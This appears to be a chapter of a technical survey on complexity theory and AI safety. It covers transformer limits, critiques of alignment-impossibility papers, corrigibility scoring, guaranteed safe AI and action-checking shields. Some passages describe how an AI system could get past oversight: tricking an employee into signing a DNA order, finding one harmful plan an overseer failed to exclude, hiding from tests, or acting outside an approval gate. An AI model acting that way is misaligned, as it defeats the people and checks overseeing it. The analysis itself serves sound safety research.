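NP-hardness alone would not be enough to create a barrier against an AI system. One of Adams's three examples of a hard problem is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on a version of this problem in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke it four years later. The general problem is NP-complete, but the cipher used instances with a hidden structure that made them easy. A barrier needs instances that are hard on average. Even then, it blocks only one route. If a DNA synthesis machine accepts only orders with a valid digital signature, an AI system may be unable to forge the signature but still able to trick an employee into signing. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter if the superintelligence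 could attack the cipher's owner instead.

Adams and Branwen disagree more about which tasks matter than about the mathematics. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Adams would probably accept that, but he thinks many arguments about superintelligence depend on it being nearly omnipotent. Hardness results count against specific claims of near-omnipotence, such as the claim that an AI could read any encrypted message without access to either end.

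### What a language model can compute

Language models might be more limited than other programs because of their architecture. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and compute the next token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from all the tokens at once, so a single pass can do a lot of work in parallel, but it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the text is.

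Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, under realistic limits on numerical precision. These are the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. TC⁰ includes multiplying two numbers, but probably not keeping track of five objects while someone repeatedly rearranges them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on a task of this kind. In most cases, models that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so the claim that a single pass cannot solve some problems in P depends on a conjecture.

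Models can get around this limit with chain of thought, in which they write intermediate tokens and read them back before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that t intermediate tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To find out which symbol the machine reads next, the transformer does three things:

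1. It adds up all the earlier moves to get the machine's current position.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
3. It reads off what the machine wrote there.

With polynomially many tokens, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P. They can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer can simulate all the passes in polynomial time. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens) and a small change to the usual architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

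No fixed budget of tokens is enough to solve every problem in P. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that, for inputs of length n, raising the budget from n to n^1.01 tokens makes new problems solvable. The same is true for any larger budget that meets some mild conditions. Even simple tasks can need long chains of thought. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that, for one idealised kind of attention, the number of tokens needed to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s grows in proportion to the string's length.

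*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that a transformer with fixed precision can't simulate every Turing machine, but an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can. These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the view that much of the reasoning text models write is useless and can be removed.

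### The claim that language models must fail

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models and the agents built on them must fail at tasks beyond a fairly low level of complexity. Landymore notes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that *Hallucination Stations* had not been peer reviewed.

For a text of N tokens, a model performs about N² × d operations regardless of what the text says, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, where n is smaller than N.

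This doesn't follow, for three reasons. The bound applies to each pass, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs far more operations before it answers. Even in one pass, n³ exceeds N² × d only if n is greater than d, which is usually in the thousands. The proof also relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more than a given amount of time but doesn't show that the paper's examples do. For example, the paper counts n³ operations for multiplying two n by n matrices, but Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes only about n^2.81.

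Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help, because a single step may already be too complex and token budgets are too small for many tasks. They cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system of language models that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately, sampling answers until one led by a set number of votes.

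Voting works because random errors rarely match often enough to win. Suppose a model picks the right move 99% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. On its own, it would almost never get through 1,000 moves. If an answer must lead by four votes to be accepted, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 1 in 100 million, and the system completes the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Voting fails if the model is wrong more often than right on some step. With 60 disks, the puzzle takes over 10¹⁸ moves, which no system could write out.

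A model can also write and run a program. Sikka and Sikka give the example of checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons if the checker tries every route. An exact method from 1962 needs about 420 million steps (20² × 2²⁰), which a laptop can finish in seconds. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous methods, can do more than one model alone.

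Part of their conclusion still holds. A model that answers in a single pass uses a fixed amount of computation, however difficult the question is. A model with tools is still an algorithm, so the worst-case limits apply to it too.

### Finding one good plan and excluding every bad one

Sikka and Sikka are also right that checking a claim can be harder than doing the task. A delivery company can use a route that is slightly too long, but someone proving that a route is the shortest must rule out every alternative. An overseer faces the same difficulty when she must show that an AI system has no way to cause harm.

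For an exact solver, showing that a harmful plan exists is as hard as showing that none does. Without an exact solver, an AI system pursuing a goal may still succeed, because it can abandon any approach that turns out to be hard and stop at the first plan that works, while its overseer has to rule out harmful plans in the hard cases too.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent ways to reach a forbidden result, and the system has a 1% chance of finding a working plan for each. Its chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. An overseer with a 99% chance of ruling out each way has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of ruling out all of them. The real figures could be quite different, because a single weakness in a verifier often affects many cases. Still, results from the 2026 verification competition fit the pattern. A simple search tool found most of the known violations but proved only a minority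 of the safe instances.

The system that acts can lose its advantage. If every route to its goal requires a particular secret key, it can't look for an easier instance. If it faces opponents and its plan must work whatever they do, it has to rule out every response that would stop it. To stay hidden, it has to rule out every test that would expose it. If it gets only one attempt, it can't rely on trial and error, so it needs good evidence in advance that its plan will work.

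The overseer can also avoid having to exclude every bad plan by requiring the system to submit each plan for approval and rejecting any that she can't show to be safe. She is then the one who needs only a single good plan. Checking a plan is quick if actions have predictable outcomes. But the check covers only the effects in her model of the world, and it is useless if the system can act without her approval.

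## What hardness results imply for guarantees of AI safety

An overseer who approves only plans she can show to be safe will reject some good ones. Several papers since 2025 make the much stronger claim that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. They usually define alignment as meeting a stated requirement on every input. Their theorems mostly build on results from earlier sections, such as the hardness of checking a ReLU network and Rice's theorem on programs. Some of the papers' conclusions go well beyond what their theorems prove.

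### Hard systems and hard inputs

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". The one about computation turns a logical formula into a policy that gives a safe output for assignments that make the formula true and an unsafe output for those that make it false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, so verifying such policies is coNP-complete.

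This proof is correct, but it describes the worst case. Yao defends that choice by arguing that a capable AI system will seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This argument confuses the worst input with the worst system. Searching for edge cases finds the worst input to a given system, which is a good reason for a specification to cover all inputs. The hardness proof relies on the worst system, a policy built around a difficult formula. Attacking a network trained to avoid collisions doesn't make it harder to verify. Yao's defence works only if the attacker also shapes the network, for example by planting a backdoor.

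Yao also claims that verification stays intractable if we accept a failure rate of one in a billion. But the proof requires the accepted rate to be below 2⁻ᵐ, so that a single bad assignment is enough to fail the policy. For a rate of one in a billion, m can be at most 29. A policy with 29 yes-or-no inputs has about 537 million possible input combinations, which a computer can try in minutes. For larger m, the proof doesn't apply at that rate, and about three billion random tests can distinguish a perfectly safe policy from one that fails more than one time in a billion.

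Another central claim is that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have zero volume, so training will almost never find one. According to the proof, the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. If so, a network with margin to spare stays safe when its weights change slightly, and the safe settings have positive volume. For example, the output of the two-unit network from the first section never exceeds 0.5 and must stay below 0.6. Changing every weight and constant by up to 0.01 raises the maximum by less than 0.08, so the network stays safe. Yao's argument that training can't find a safe policy, and another about learning from data, both assume that safe policies have zero volume.

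### Consistent readings of a set of rules

In constitutional AI, a company gives a language model written principles and trains it using its own judgements of whether its answers follow them. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether a model can verify that it has understood such principles. Young gives each ambiguous term two possible meanings, adds constraints that rule out some combinations, and asks whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. The terms correspond to variables and the constraints to clauses, so this is 3-SAT restated and is NP-complete.

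Young's example has three terms. "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- A model that does what users ask has to record conversations.
- A model that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests.

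Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Each constraint links only two terms, and a fast exact algorithm solves every problem of that kind, however many terms the problem has in total. The hardness proof requires constraints that link three terms.

A quick answer doesn't rule out that a model's interpretation was completely verified, contrary to Young's conclusion, because the principles are the same for every question and a developer could check them once in advance. A satisfiability solver would also handle a few dozen terms in well under a second. A different difficulty in the example is that five readings are consistent but the company presumably meant only one, and more computing power can't determine which.

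Young published the paper in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The other four impossibility papers discussed here are preprints with no journal or conference listed, so it is best to treat them as unreviewed.

### Testing a system and reading its weights

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. The first of the paper's two theorems combines known results that exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for transformers that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have a fixed context window and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness applies to them. Transformers may still be harder to verify than ReLU networks. Großmann (2026) cites a proof in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that checking even simple properties of one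 idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete.

The second theorem is about the limits of testing, since a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs and an unsafe system might behave well on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that stores one number, θ, and takes an input x between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same output for every input outside the narrow range from 0.04 to 0.06, so tests outside that range can't tell them apart.

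But an engineer who can open the file only has to compare θ with 0.05. That check is sound and complete, and it takes one step. Even a tester who can't open the file needs only one input, x = 0.05, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's estimate of how many aligned systems a tester must miss assumes that an adversary sets the boundary for alignment after the tester has chosen the inputs. A real tester, however, knows the specification from the start.

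If P equalled NP, the second barrier would disappear for ReLU networks with linear specifications, because a polynomial-time exact solver would exist. Agarwal says the barrier would remain. But such a solver covers infinitely many inputs without testing them one by one, as the proof for the two-unit network did. The theorem limits people who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, such as an outside auditor without access to the weights.

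### Every possible machine

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the same three-way conflict from logic. The argument uses Rice's theorem for systems with unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. For any program, one can write a sentence that is true of a finite table exactly when the table records a halting run of the program. The negation of that sentence holds in all finite structures exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

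This rules out a general method of certifying safety on every possible finite machine at once. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that it is decidable whether one fixed finite machine has a safety property, and an engineer usually wants to know only that. The paper adds that deciding this can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and that if P differs from PSPACE, no method faster than exponential exists for some specifications. The second claim is too strong, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods.

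The more original part of the paper is about systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update changes the program's safety status. The paper concludes from this that no algorithm can predict whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if we know the current one is.

The paper's own example contradicts that conclusion. A program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. If the current program is safe, the next version is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. The undecidability in this example comes from programs whose current safety is unknown. The conclusion holds for other update rules, such as one where the new version begins by running an arbitrary program that the old one selects.

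An engineer can avoid such rules by restricting what an update may change. For example, a fixed final step that keeps a steering command in range still works however the system rewrites everything before it. Gumbau Mezquita treats these restrictions as a loss of generality, which is fair, but a system can still learn a great deal within them.

The paper also argues that an AI supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and therefore needs a supervisor of its own. A proof checker is an exception because it can be far simpler than the system that finds the proofs, provided it may reject systems that come without a proof.

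### A limit on proving complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each action of an AI system as a string containing the input, the output and the policy. The theorem states that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the proof system can't prove that any particular string both complies with the policy and has complexity above n.

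The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a proof system could prove such a statement for n = 1 trillion, meaning that a particular string has no description shorter than a trillion bits. We could then write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then prints the string. That program might be only a few million bits long, and it would itself be a description of the string, which contradicts the statement.

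Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action above some level of complexity, whatever its computing power. But the theorem only prevents a verifier from proving that a string is complex, and a verifier can certify that an action is safe without proving anything about complexity. Suppose the policy requires a car's speed to stay below 50. If the input is a trillion bits of random sensor noise and the output is a speed of 30, a verifier can certify the action by comparing 30 with 50. Hasan's theorem would hold even if the policy allowed every action, although certifying compliance would then be trivial.

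The paper recommends that each action carry its own proof of compliance. This is reasonable advice, but a fixed checker that accepts such a proof has certified the action, so the advice would be impossible to follow if the paper's conclusion were right.

### Systems built to be verifiable

A designer can still choose which systems to build under a general impossibility theorem. Großmann, who doubts that general guarantees of alignment are possible, notes that the worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The designer can assemble a system from verified parts, stay within a class that is easy to check, or prove one particular system safe.

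*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends the first approach. It accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It proposes building models from a finite set of operations, each proven to be aligned, and requiring every model to halt.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could receive a number n, simulate some machine for n steps, and give an unsafe output if the machine has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. Limiting the size of the input would make the question decidable, though possibly still intractable.

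Building a system from proven parts can work if the proven property still holds when the parts are combined. For the office robot, "go to the lab" and "get coffee" are each harmless alone, but together they can break the rule against having coffee in the lab. The designer therefore has to prove that the rule is an invariant of the combined system.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a restricted class of corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, shut itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to let it act. Nayebi scores its behaviour on five terms: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights the terms so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

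Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points. Weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting earns 43 points for deference and either alternative loses 43, a difference of 86. Truthfulness can change the score by at most 44 points, caution by 21 and the task by 20, for a total of 85. The term for keeping the switch working doesn't count against waiting, because waiting leaves the switch working. The best policy is therefore always to wait.

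The theorem covers an agent that perfectly maximises this score. Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent has learned the score imperfectly. With the weights above, the probability of failure is below 1% if the agent perfectly maximises a learned score that is off by at most 0.001 in every possible situation. But if the learned score is a neural network, proving this limit on its error is another verification problem, and approximating a network's largest output is NP-hard in general.

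Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after a hacker has modified it. But a randomised algorithm can certify safety for a limited number of steps in polynomial time. These results are compatible because the second restricts both the time and the kind of answer. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. The proof of a net benefit assumes, among other things, that the person shuts the agent off whenever its action would be worse than doing nothing, given what the person knows.

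### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people can control very capable AI only if its software and hardware come with machine-checked proofs of safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, developed a more general proposal called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
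- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't

In the lane-keeping example from the section on proofs, the world model is the rule that each step halves the car's distance from the centre and adds at most 1 metre, the specification is that the car never reaches the wall at 3 metres, and the proof is the barrier at 2 metres. Nobody has to verify the AI system that designed the controller, because the proof is about the controller itself.

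Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. A gust that pushes the car 2.5 metres can send it from 2 metres to 3.5, through the wall, and the proof is still valid. The specification also omits pedestrians. Dickson thinks the problem is much worse for the dangers that worry people most. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus, a verifier would need a model that predicts how any DNA sequence would affect people. Nobody has such a model, and Dickson doesn't expect AI to supply one soon. On this view, the world model and the specification fail before complexity becomes a problem.

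Supporters reply that every guarantee in engineering depends on a model, and that a model can be cautious without being exact. If gusts might reach 1.4 metres, the designer can use that figure in the model, and the proof still works because the car stays within 2.8 metres of the centre. At 1.5 metres the proof fails because the car could touch the wall, so the designer needs a better controller. Supporters also suggest comparing the model's predictions with measurements while the system runs, and switching to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. Where the full property is too hard to prove, they would prove narrower ones, such as that a DNA synthesis machine accepts only orders with a valid digital signature.

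These replies are convincing for systems governed by physics that engineers already understand. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop the approach for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. The replies are much weaker for a system that talks to people, because we have no equation that bounds how people might respond to a persuasive message. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any response, so the verifier could approve very little.

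Complexity still matters when the model is good, so designers also have to choose controllers that have short proofs.

### Shields that check one action at a time

An engineer can add a shield, a small program that checks each action before an AI system takes it, instead of proving in advance that the system always behaves well. The check doesn't depend on how the system chose the action, so the system can be a neural network far too large to verify.

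A shield has to check more than the immediate result of an action. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its controller, which chooses an action once a second, chooses to accelerate by 2 metres per second. The car will cover 11 metres in the next second, so it won't hit an obstacle 15 metres ahead in that time. But it will then be moving at 12 metres per second with only 4 metres left. If its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second each second, it needs 12 metres to stop. The shield should therefore allow the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 11 + 12 = 23 metres away.

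If the shield blocks the action, the car brakes. The previous check guaranteed that the car had room to stop, so braking is always safe. By the same reasoning as for an invariant, the car never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever actions the neural network outputs.

This guarantee depends on several conditions. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, stopping from 12 metres per second takes 24 metres, so a shield designed for dry roads will allow some fatal accelerations. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the shield must subtract 3 metres from every reading. The shield must also finish its calculation before the car needs to act, and brake if it runs out of time. It is useless if the neural network can control the accelerator without going through it.

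For AI systems that can take almost any action on a computer, the difficulty is specifying which actions are safe. Großmann cites a 2021 proof that no algorithm can always decide whether an action of a sufficiently general system will cause harm. A sound shield can avoid having to decide this by approving only actions that pass a simple test, such as whether they only read files in one folder, and blocking the rest, including many harmless ones.

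The trade-off is worse for text. Großmann also cites a 2026 result in which researchers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A sound filter for such a model would also have to block harmless prompts.

### How to read a guarantee

Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state what it covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal points out that this figure was measured on an internal set of test prompts and provides no guarantee for other prompts.

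A mathematical certificate needs the same scrutiny. Agarwal trained a ReLU network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation, the quick bounding method from the section on approximation, proved this for part of that range of inputs. The table applies five questions to the largest region certified by this method.

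| Question | Why it matters | Agarwal's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the property? | A system can meet a specification and still behave badly | The output is at least 0.5 |
| Which inputs does it cover? | The proof guarantees nothing outside them | 49% of the square |
| Which arithmetic does it assume? | Rounding can invalidate a proof about real numbers | Agarwal doesn't mention any protection against rounding errors |
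| What is the environment model? | Harm often depends on what happens after the output | None, since the output doesn't control anything |
| How does it count unsettled cases? | "Unknown" is not evidence of safety | Larger regions count as inconclusive, not as safe |

The way unsolved instances are counted can change the headline figure. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of 3,373 instances safe (59%) and left 209 unsolved. Counting those 209 as safe because the tool found no violation would raise the figure to 65%.

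A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Agarwal didn't fix the random seed for training, so anyone who repeats the experiment will get a slightly different network and must verify it separately.

Agarwal presents the uncertified 51% as confirmation that a fast, sound verifier must leave some cases undecided. Some of that 51% may be unsafe, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid. But interval bounds are loose, and this network is small enough to check exactly. Its 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could check the whole square by solving one small linear program per region.
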